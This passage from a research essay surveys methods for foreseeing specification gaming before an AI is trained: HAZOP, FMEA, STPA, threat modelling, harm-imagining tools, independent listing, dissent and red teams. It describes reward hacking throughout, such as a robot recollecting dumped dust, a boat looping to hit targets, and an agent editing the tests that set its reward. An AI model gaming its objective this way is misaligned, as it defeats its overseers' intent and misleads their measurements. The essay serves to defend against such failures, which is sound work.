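A more specific version would describe the result in terms of the task. P25, whose agent stood at the water and never ate, could have been asked, "The agent earned as much reward as your four numbers allow, and it was hungry at all 200 steps. How?" An agent that is always hungry has few ways to collect positive rewards, so standing at the water would be a fairly natural answer. P25 would still have had to compare the rewards for standing there and going for food. Participant P23 already knew about the strategy and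 still submitted a faulty reward.

It is less clear how much the prompt would help with stranger strategies. Asking for a useless result might make specifiers less likely to overlook the lagoon strategy for being bad, but the strategy would still be unusual, and in the earlier illustration that alone kept its chance of coming to mind at 1%. Specifiers might also still overlook it partly because it is bad. Morris and colleagues found that foods people liked kept coming to mind when they were trying to think of a meal they would hate.

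The wording could also make people too inventive. Told that a pathological solution exists, they may describe elaborate strategies that the system could never carry out or that would score poorly. Each item therefore needs a rough check of its score before anyone changes the objective. Failing to find a convincing answer in ten minutes is also poor evidence that the objective is safe, for the same reason that a short list is.

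A fair test would separate the new content of the prompt from the certainty. Researchers could randomly give specifiers one of four questions about the same reward function:

| | Asks about any failure | Asks about a top score with a useless result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is possible | How might this project fail? | How might the system earn the top score with a useless result? |
| Failure is certain | The project failed; how? | The system earned the top score and the result was useless; how? |

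Everyone would write alone for the same length of time, so that private writing could not explain the results. The researchers could then compare the lists with strategies that trained agents found. If the two questions in the right-hand column did equally well, and better than those on the left, the benefit would come from asking about high scores, and specifiers could get it without pretending that anything had already failed. Some participants should answer about their own objective and others about a stranger's, since people are presumably less tempted to blame something else when they didn't write the objective.

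## Guidewords, checklists and tools that suggest harms

In a premortem, people answer one question about a whole plan with whatever comes to mind. In other methods, they divide the system into parts and ask a fixed set of questions about each one, including parts that nobody was worried about. Engineers use such methods for chemical plants, hospitals use them for risky treatments, and software developers use them for security. A specifier who used one would have to consider some unattractive and unusual possibilities because they came next on the list.

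### Guidewords

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, grew out of work at the chemical company ICI in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*. It now has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A textbook from the University of Idaho gives roughly these steps:

1. Choose a component and state what it should do.
2. Choose a parameter, such as flow or temperature.
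3. Combine the parameter with a guideword to get a deviation, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow".
4. Look for causes and consequences of the deviation, and check whether existing protections are adequate.
5. Repeat with the other guidewords, then with the other parameters.

The usual guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, defines "reverse" as the logical opposite of the intention and "other than" as a complete substitution.

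In the example of the robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each gram of dust, the component is the robot and the parameter is the dust it collects.

| Guideword | Deviation | What the robot might do | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | It collects more dirt than the floor had | Knocks over a plant pot and collects the soil | Rises |
| Less | It collects less dust than it should | Stops early with a flat battery | Falls |
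| Reverse | Dust comes out of the robot | Tips out its bin and collects the dust again | Rises |
| Other than | It collects something that isn't dust | Scrapes fibres from the carpet | Rises |

The guideword "reverse" leads to the strategy of dumping dirt and collecting it again, but only in two steps. The guideword itself gives "dust comes out of the robot", which an engineer might record as a leaky bin and fix with a better seal. To identify specification gaming, someone must then ask whether the deviation could raise the score. HAZOP doesn't include that question because chemical plants don't optimize a score. Specifiers could add the question as a final column, as in the table.

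None of the four rows includes jamming the scale that weighs the dust. To find that strategy, a person would have to list the scale's reading as a parameter and apply "more" to it, which gives "the scale shows more dust than the bin contains". So a person can use every guideword and still miss a failure by leaving a parameter off the list.

For the boat race, "no progress around the course" would have been a useful deviation to consider. Someone who knew that targets reappear might then have worked out that the boat could stay in a lagoon and keep hitting them. The goblins are harder to foresee this way. "More creature metaphors" describes what happened, but only someone already thinking about creature metaphors would have chosen them as a parameter.

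### Failing steps and unsafe commands

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a map of a process. A team lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects, and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. The team then multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*).

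Shebl and colleagues object that multiplying the scores has no clear meaning because the scores only rank failures. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the first score, severity, by one point changes these products to 256 and 216.

For AI objectives, the probability score could cause a more serious problem. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designers think of the robot tipping out its bin, but find it far-fetched and score it 6 for severity, 1 for probability and 5 for detectability. The product is 30, so it ranks below a flat battery, whose scores of 3, 8 and 2 give 48. But if tipping out the bin improves the robot's score on its objective and training finds that strategy, the robot may do it all day, rather than occasionally by accident. A probability of 9 would raise the product to 270. Specifiers therefore need to judge probability by how well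 a strategy scores on the objective and how easily training could find it, instead of by how odd it sounds.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding unsafe control actions, which are commands that can lead to harm even when every component works. The team maps which controllers give which commands, then asks whether harm could follow if a controller fails to give a command, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, a robot vacuum can safely be told to empty its bin at the charging dock, but the same command is unsafe in the middle of the carpet.

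This suits specification gaming better than looking for broken parts, because a system can game its objective while every part works correctly. But the commands can be hard to list. The vacuum cleaner may not have one called "empty the bin", and if it learned to control its motors directly, tipping might be a sequence of small movements that no one would list as a command. A coding agent's tools are easier to list, and "edit the test file" is clearly unsafe when the tests determine the agent's reward.

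### Methods that assume an attacker

In threat modelling, the equivalent practice in software security, analysts assume that someone is searching for weaknesses. That assumption also fits an optimiser fairly well, although the optimiser has no hostile motive.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, prompts developers to consider six kinds of threat to each part of a system: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Jamming the scale would count as tampering. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. For the vacuum cleaner, the goal could be "earn points without cleaning the house":

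- Collect the same dust twice, for example by tipping out the bin.
- Make new dirt, for example by scraping the carpet.
- Collect things that aren't dirt, such as coins.
- Make the scale read too high, for example by jamming it.

This tree starts with the score, so every branch is a candidate for specification gaming and nobody has to filter out ordinary faults such as flat batteries. But it is easy to draw once the answers are known. An attack tree can lack a branch, as the car fault trees did, and its readers may not notice.

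The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed twelve threat-modelling methods. It recommended none above the others and advised developers to choose according to their project.

### How much structured methods miss

MacGregor's *Results Matter* cites an analysis of 21 major US industrial incidents between 1998 and 2008. The most common contributing failure was that a hazard review had missed a credible cause. Such reviews commonly use HAZOP. But incident records leave out the accidents that reviews prevented, so comparing complete lists is fairer.

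#### Two methods in one clinic

Potts and colleagues formed two groups of five people from the anticoagulation service, matched by profession. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One used a version of FMEA and found 72 risks, and the other answered "what if" questions and found 61. With partial matches counted as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the what-if group's risks, and the what-if group found 32% of the FMEA group's. A capture-recapture estimate gives a total of about 190 risks, and the two lists together contained roughly 110 of them.

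The methods may not explain all of this difference. The FMEA session lasted six hours and the other lasted two. Each method was also used by only one group, so some of the difference must come from the people in each group. If the methods also lead people to find different risks, the estimate of 190 is too high.

The risks that both groups missed are more worrying. Earlier investigations had found serious communication problems between the clinic and other services, especially family doctors, but both lists largely omitted these because the task diagram covered only what the clinic controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Only a narrower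 item, about patients understanding a new dose, reached the list.

Software developers narrow their analyses in a similar way. In 96 STRIDE analyses of one system, the analysts wrote down 640 assumptions and used them mainly to exclude threats. Analysts must exclude some threats to finish an analysis, but an assumption such as "the robot will only empty its bin at the dock" excludes the strategy that a specifier needs to find.

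#### Missing doses

Teams at two hospitals carried out FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and Shebl and colleagues compared the results with the hospitals' incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had listed.

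This is a small sample, and it includes only incidents that staff chose to report. But an omitted dose is an ordinary failure in a process the teams knew well, and applying the guideword "no" to the parameter "dose" produces it. A HAZOP would probably have caught it, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The teams apparently mapped the steps without asking what would happen if one never took place.

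AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, summarises another study in which separate groups used FMEA to analyse the same process and reached different conclusions about which failures were possible and how severe they would be.

#### Rival contractors and oil engineers

Agreement between separate hazard lists can improve over time. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects. Midway through, they had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, or about half of each list. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, or more than 85% of each list.

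The midway figures include hazards from optional features that the customer later dropped. A different auditor matched the lists each time, so more generous matching could account for some of the improvement. The estimated total at the end was 47 hazards, one more than the contractors had found between them. That estimate is probably too low, because the two teams shared a method and a standard. One contractor had also missed excessive vibration, and the other had missed inadequate ventilation. If experienced safety engineers can overlook those hazards, a specifier may well overlook stranger ones.

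MacGregor compared HAZOP with a method in which analysts follow the flow through a plant's drawings and consider the failure of each component in turn. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 different causes of trouble and the other method produced 93. At a gas well, the numbers were 67 and 119. Among other things, the HAZOP teams missed many failures that affect a whole site, such as a loss of power.

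MacGregor runs an engineering company and promotes the rival method. A longer list of causes also isn't necessarily a better one, and the HAZOP teams found causes that the drawings could not reveal, such as problems with the location of equipment. At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team listed almost as many causes as the rival method in the first section of the plant but only a fifth as many in the last. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. There was no similar decline at the gas well, but working through a long list of prompts is tiring, and anyone using one might do well to start with a different section on a different day.

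#### Threat modelling

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE with 57 master's students in computer science and measured how many valid threats the students found per hour. Reviewers of STRIDE's record judged that it produces false threats at a moderately low rate and overlooks threats at a moderately high rate.

Another comparison gave each team one of three methods for finding threats. Teams using STRIDE reported few false threats, but their results were inconsistent and seemed to depend more on who was in the team than on the method. Teams using Security Cards, a deck of prompts on topics such as attackers' motives and abilities, together found almost every type of threat but also reported many false ones. The third method, in which people imagine a particular attacker, gave more consistent results but tended to reveal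 only some types of threat.

The cards' pattern may be the best of the three for someone specifying an objective. A false alarm does little harm if someone can quickly estimate the suspected strategy's score, whereas an overlooked strategy may waste a whole training run. Consistency between teams is less valuable than it sounds, because they can agree by all missing the same things.

The clinic, contractor and oil studies compared structured methods with each other. None included a group that spent the same time in ordinary discussion, so they can't show whether structure helped people list a wider range of harms. They are better evidence that one structured analysis is not enough.

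### Failures of imagination in AI research

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS began asking for statements about the possible harmful effects of submitted work. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 accepted papers. Some of the statements treated harm as caused only by malicious users, and others suggested that theoretical work was exempt. According to one, a method's failure might confuse engineers but would have no negative ethical or social consequences.

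Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too narrow to capture what actually happens. They argue that such failures occur even when people have long, well-researched checklists. A general checklist can't account for the differences between technologies, and its readers often can't see its writers' assumptions. It may even leave them with a "limited" imagination of which harms are worth considering. Boyarskaya and colleagues want developers to think about who might be affected, how people can use the system, and the circumstances in which harm could occur.

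They offer this diagnosis as a conjecture. Impact statements contain only what researchers were willing to write in a paper they wanted accepted, so some may have thought of harms and left them out. The proposed remedy is also a set of prompts, which people could come to treat as another checklist.

### Farsight

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool to help people imagine harms while they write prompts for a language model. It finds news reports of AI incidents related to the prompt and has a language model suggest possible uses, the people each use might affect, and ways it could harm them. Users can explore and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram, which a simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out.

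In an earlier study of ten people who write such prompts, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing them.

The main experiment had 42 participants, all from one large technology company. They first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list harms of a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm modelling with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again for up to ten minutes without help.

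| Aid used in the second task | Change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

All three groups had the same practice, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from each other. The guide may also have tired its users. Three of the 14 listed fewer harms afterwards, which the researchers attributed to the mental effort it required. The experiment had no group that worked unaided throughout, so it can't show how much of the gap came from Farsight helping and how much from the guide hindering.

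The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly in any group, but the ratings are too noisy to show that the longer lists were just as good. Seven raters scored the harms, three to each harm, without knowing which aid each person had used. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the harm that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation received likelihood ratings of 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

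#### From mechanisms to users

Wang and colleagues also found that most participants at first came up with harms by thinking of ways the system could fail, such as a wrong summary, an invented fact or insecure data storage. After using any of the three aids, more of them started from a user and a situation, such as a student with homework to finish. Farsight had the strongest effect. One participant described moving from "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective" to thinking about the people who use the product.

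This is probably an improvement for someone worried about social harm, but it may be of little use to a specifier. Suppose developers train the article summariser with a grader that gives a point for each fact from the article. The summariser could score well by stringing together names, dates and figures that nobody would want to read. Someone thinking about users might list students who cheat, patients who miss a warning and scammers who summarise stolen documents. All of these could happen even if the objective were perfect, and listing them would not help the specifier foresee the string of names, dates and figures.

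A longer list of harms therefore does not necessarily contain more ways to game an objective. Participants could use both approaches at once, so the aids may have added a way of thinking without removing the old one. Thinking about failures also does not guarantee that anyone will consider outputs that score highly, since some failures, such as an invented fact, might lower the score. Still, a reviewer who asks how the summariser works seems closer to finding the string of names than one who asks who will read the summary.

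The experiment also suggests that people can keep using the questions they practise with, at least until the next task. Several participants adopted Farsight's sequence of uses, people and harms as their own method. A tool that taught a sequence of score, shortcut and effect might be equally easy to learn. One participant remarked that people generally "don't like thinking about bad things too much", so the tool would also need to overcome some reluctance.

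### RiskLens and similar tools

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. Their system ranks the incidents by their likely relevance to a given product, based on shared features such as technology, industry and type of user, and on how similar the descriptions are. Users then see the top incidents with possible scenarios for their own product, risk ratings and suggested precautions.

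RiskLens's ranking beat a simpler one, based only on similar wording, in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. On products added later, it won 85.3% of 150. The judge was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking system. The system was therefore trained to predict the ratings of the same model that judged it. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the comparisons and made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86% of them, which is some evidence that the model's judgments are sensible. But the results show only that RiskLens picks incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant, not that people who read those incidents foresee more failures.

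A later version, with 13 extra features, won 91.4% of its comparisons. Tang and colleagues had also changed the judging criteria, based on the same interviews that had suggested the features, so the increase doesn't show that the ranking itself improved.

The interviews came from a study of 21 students and researchers who had experience with AI. Participants drew diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the diagrams if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. One participant, who had started with technical risks, added ethical and governance concerns. But the study had no comparison group and only the participants rated the plans, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. People who have spent an hour or two on a plan may well think it has improved, whatever tool they used.

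The expanded system's weights also create a problem for specifiers, because a match in deployment setting adds 0.84 to an incident's raw score while a match in failure mechanism adds only 0.36. For the vacuum cleaner, other things being equal, a privacy scandal involving another household device would therefore rank above the boat that circled to hit the same targets. Yet the boat is the more useful precedent, because its behavior is much the same as collecting the same dust twice. Specifiers might get better results from a version that gave mechanism the most weight.

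Tang and colleagues describe three related tools. AHA! generates examples of harm to particular groups of people, ExploreGen suggests uses for a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Like Farsight, all three start from uses or consequences rather than from what a system is rewarded for.

### Do checklists narrow attention?

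Some evidence supports the objection that checklists limit people to the items listed. Students in Bond and colleagues' study missed more of their own goals after seeing four examples, and the clinic's staff set aside a known danger because it didn't fit their form. The designers who copied a sample coffee cup responded to an example in much the same way.

But those prompts differ in how specific they are. A list of past incidents gives people particular failures to copy, while a guideword such as "reverse" gives only a kind of change, and people have to work out the specific failure themselves. People can still use guidewords by rote, and Primatech warns that teams who take deviations from a standard set this way will probably miss important ones.

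Even a well-used method covers only some types of hazard. Caseley and colleagues report earlier research by Suokas in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards of the type it covers, but 71% of those in accident reports. The two percentages come from different sets of hazards, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the method doesn't cover.

Changing the order of work is probably better than giving up checklists. Reviewers could list their own ideas first, then apply guidewords to the objective and to how it is measured, and look at past incidents last. A final question such as "have all possibilities been objectively considered?", which the Government of Western Australia suggests to HAZOP teams, is unlikely to add much, because Gettys found that people are poor at noticing what is missing from their own lists.

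Potts and colleagues also advise teams to record issues that fall outside the scope of an analysis and to return to them regularly. For example, someone who has worked through every guideword for "dust collected" might still have a vague worry about the scale. That worry belongs on the list even if no question prompted it.

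## Independent listing, dissent and red teams

A colleague might have thought of the vacuum cleaner's scale straight away, perhaps because they once repaired one. Asking more people lengthens a list of failure modes only if they think of different things.

An extreme case comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and describe them in documents called model cards. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found 64,116 cards with a section on risks, but 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most of them still contained the site's template text. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards.

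Even reviewers who think independently can find the same failure modes. Suppose an objective has 20 failure modes, five of each of four kinds. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any given failure mode of the kind they know best, and a 10% chance of finding any other.

| Reviewers | Failure modes found, on average |
|---|---|
| One | 5.5 |
| Four who know the same kind best | 10.2 |
| Eight who know the same kind best | 13.5 |
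| Four who each know a different kind best | 17.1 |

The reviewers are individually equally good, but it would take 16 similar ones to match the four different ones. The numbers are invented, and no specifier could choose reviewers this precisely, because nobody knows in advance which kinds of failure exist.

### Listing alone, then pooling

In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block at Yale compared groups that brainstormed together with the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced about twice as many ideas when their lists were pooled. In a meta-analysis of the research up to 1991, Mullen, Johnson and Salas also found that groups that talked produced fewer ideas than separate individuals, and that the groups' ideas were worse. The gap was wider when groups were larger, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of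 writing them down.

Researchers have proposed several causes. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others may forget or drop their ideas while they wait. People may fear being judged, or leave the work to the rest of the group. They may also converge on the ideas they hear, much as designers copy an example.

Mullen and colleagues thought their results fitted social causes, such as fear of judgement, better than waiting to speak. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) had reported four experiments to separate the causes. People produced more when they expected to be assessed individually, which suggests some loafing, but working in a group still made a major difference. Diehl and Stroebe later objected that the meta-analysis could not show which cause mattered most. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades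 of this research, agrees with them and identifies waiting to speak as the major cause.

The dispute has little effect on the remedy, since people who write alone don't have to wait and can't copy each other. Fear and loafing are harder to remove together, because anonymous lists reduce fear but also hide who contributed nothing. One person could collect signed lists and show the team a combined version without names.

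These experiments counted ideas but not the categories they fell into, and Keysor and colleagues' comparison of group and individual premortems measured only confidence. There is therefore strong evidence that listing separately produces more ideas, but only suggestive evidence that it covers more categories.

Discussion may still widen a list if it comes at the right point. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants named possible harms of AI systems before the systems were deployed. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. One group got no story about the system, another got a story, and a third got a story and an interactive discussion. In the group without a story, 79% of the answers concerned worse health or the loss of services or privacy.

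The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 bits without a story, 2.93 with one and 3.70 with a story and discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. Several types, including political harms, appeared only after discussion. This is a large difference in the range of harms, which matters to a specifier. But the discussion group also had an extra activity that kept them thinking about the problem, and the figures describe each group's combined answers, so they don't show how much any one person's list widened.

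### Assigned and sincere dissent

A team that is too comfortable with its objective can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they really think. In dialectical inquiry, a related method, the critic also argues for an alternative. Charles Schwenk combined the research on devil's advocates in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard one made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that both methods had outperformed expert advice given without any conflict.

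Doing better in that comparison is fairly easy, because almost any challenge could improve on unquestioned advice. The studies also measured the quality of judgements and decisions, which a devil's advocate might improve by making people take one known objection seriously, without identifying any new failure modes.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-playing can reproduce the effects of real disagreement. Nemeth recounts an experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) in which a sincere dissenter and an assigned devil's advocate made identical arguments. Researchers coded the thoughts that listeners wrote down and found that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

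*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared how a sincere dissenter and three devil's advocates affected the number and quality of solutions people produced. The group knew that one advocate believed the assigned position and that another rejected it, but did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter stimulated better results than all three. Since even the advocate who believed the position did worse, the role itself may weaken the effect, because listeners can tell themselves that the person is only doing a job.

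Nemeth's broader theory is that a minority view makes people think in more varied directions, while a majority view makes them converge. Martin and Hewstone tested this in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* by showing people a problem with one of three solutions, then asking them to solve a similarly structured problem. At least one of their results contradicted the theory, so the case for sincere dissent is weaker than Nemeth's experiments suggest.

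Evidence from teams is also mixed. De Dreu and Weingart cite research from 2002 in which teams made better decisions when members had disagreed before the discussion. Yet their own meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict about their work tended to perform worse. Poor performance may itself cause conflict, but a specifier shouldn't assume that more argument is always better.

A manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but can look for people who already disagree. For example, two engineers could each draft an objective for the vacuum cleaner without consulting each other. If one draft rewards collected dust and the other rewards clean floors, each engineer has a real reason to look for faults in the other's draft. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI objectives.

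### What changes the failures that red teams find

Red-teamers have to think of a way a system might fail before they can make it fail, so the same limits on option generation apply to them. Most research on AI red teams describes how they work or counts successful attempts. Very little of it compares the range of failures found by different teams.

#### Background

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that social media companies at first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. *STAR* (2024) describes a similar skew in AI red teams. In earlier studies, most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most testing was in English.

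In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people from regional universities in South Korea, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. Participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination to test language models for this bias. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that other testers would have missed the same failures. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A tester from outside the group could therefore produce a failure and not recognise it.

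Recruiting by demographic group may change a list in ways a team doesn't expect. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) collected scenarios about personal chatbots and found that people who had experienced discrimination described desirable effects less often. But people of colour described more desirable effects for individuals than white participants did, which surprised the researchers.

Rao and colleagues provide the best comparison by category. They classified 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, 869 real incidents, and the risks developers mentioned on model cards.

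| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers concentrated on bias and technical failures, which made up over 80% of the risks they mentioned. Researchers gave far more space to privacy and effects on society, so a combined list would be broader than either. Malicious use and misinformation made up a smaller share of the risks each group mentioned than of incidents, and Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot. That term is a little strong for the researchers, since 17% of the 967 risks they mentioned, or about 160, fell into these two categories. These shares also don't show which incidents either group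 would have foreseen.

An AI pursuing its own goals, probably the closest category to specification gaming, accounted for less than 1% of both the risks in developers' model cards and the incidents in news reports. Someone specifying an AI's objective is therefore unlikely to find many pathological solutions in either source.

#### Numbers

According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), ordinary users find subtle failures that experts overlook, especially ones that arise only in particular settings, and no fixed pool of testers can cover everything people might type into a model. This supports changing who does the testing, since the discovery curve shows that extra reviewers who all search alike are slow to find a rare failure.

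*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-teaming exercises, including one that enrolled 457 US residents. Its participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams may lack diversity and favour the developer's own categories of harm. They don't report a comparison with an in-house team, so it is unclear whether the 457 participants found many new kinds of failure or the same ones many times. The organisers had also chosen the three scenarios in advance.

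#### Instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined its subcategories. The paper concludes that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover.

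They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms in more or less detail, and gave them to an automated tester. The tester succeeded in 18.3% of attempts when the instructions named a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31).

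Instructions with examples led to success in 21.7% of attempts, compared with 14.4% without them. This doesn't mean that examples broaden a search, because someone who repeats one successful attempt 20 times has a perfect success rate but has found only one kind of failure. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the tester a pattern to imitate, which sounds a lot like fixation. Other differences between the instructions with and without examples could also explain part of the gap. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people.

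Categories can narrow a search even when a team is trying to be thorough. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) fixed 22 categories before starting. Another considered a set of test questions representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy. A test set can meet that standard and still miss risks that the taxonomy leaves out.

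Some red teams do add categories. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's team helps define harms that existing tests don't measure, such as the malicious use of a model's improved ability to persuade. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that outside testers help broaden the areas tested. Both papers are companies' accounts of their own practice, and neither gives a figure for how often red teams add categories.

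### Outsiders and rewards for reported flaws

Web browsers provide better data on outsiders because their developers have kept public records for years. Google and Mozilla pay bounties to people who report security flaws in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and in Firefox. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 Chromium reports, almost half of them from outsiders, and 6,066 Firefox reports, 30% of them from outsiders.

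Outsiders and employees reported significantly different mixes of flaws. In Chromium, employees most often reported programs reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for them, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. In Firefox, both groups reported the same type most often, but they tended to find flaws in different parts of the browser. With thousands of reports, even small differences can be statistically significant, and a different mix doesn't mean that either group found types the other never did. Still, the evidence that outsiders complement an internal team is much firmer here than in the AI studies.

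Repeats made up 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox ones. They tended to come soon after the first report, which suggests that several people quickly find a limited pool of easy flaws, while a larger number stay hidden for a long time. In both browsers, people also rediscovered critical flaws, which earn the highest payments, more often than most other flaws. Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounties should depend on more than severity. Payment may have caused some of this repetition by drawing people to the same targets, but the records aren't enough to tell how much.

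Rewards can also attract invalid reports. Computer Weekly reports that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received seven submissions in 16 hours, none of which identified a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the bounty in early 2026 to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports.

Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that they soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI-written reports. Nearly all reporters now seem to use AI, and the project gets very detailed duplicates. Stenberg heard of the same trend from many other open-source projects, so better AI tools probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounty does. Duplicates would be expected if people with different backgrounds searched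 with similar tools.

Bounties for AI systems also restrict what people look for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that Meta's programme covered only privacy and security issues, while Google's covered a list of abuses such as extracting training data. Under its *Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI considers flaws outside the listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, so the goblins would probably not have qualified.

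### Reviewing an objective before training

Red teams usually test a finished system, so they can try something, watch the response and adjust their next attempt. Reviewers of a draft objective have no agent to watch and must use a formula to predict how one would behave. Muslimani and colleagues found that practitioners did this only slightly better than chance. The specifier also needs the reviewers' ideas before training, while the objective is still easy to change.

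*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that teams should examine development processes and incentives as well as the product, which would include the objective. Some methods already work before a system exists. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, warn that experts may narrow the range of harms considered. They gave participants short scenarios in which an AI for hiring or diagnosing disease showed a particular bias, and asked what harm could follow. But someone specifying an objective needs people to find the fault, which these scenarios already supplied.

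The studies of groups, dissent and outsiders suggest a reasonable procedure, although no experiment has tested it on objectives. Each reviewer would get the draft objective and a description of what the system can sense and do, but not the specifier's account of how it ought to behave, which could act as a fixating example. Reviewers would work alone to list pathological solutions, and discuss them only after someone had combined the lists. For the vacuum cleaner, a technician who repairs sensors, a professional cleaner and someone who enjoys finding loopholes in games would probably produce lists that overlap less than those of three engineers from the same team.

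If the specifier offers a reward, it should go to the first report of each new kind of failure, so that a fifth way for the agent to make dirt earns nothing extra. This would give reviewers a reason to present one failure as several, so the lists should be merged before anyone is paid. Keeping each reviewer's original list would also let the team compare it with what the trained agent does and see whose search method found something the others missed.

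## Using optimisers and language models to find unforeseen strategies

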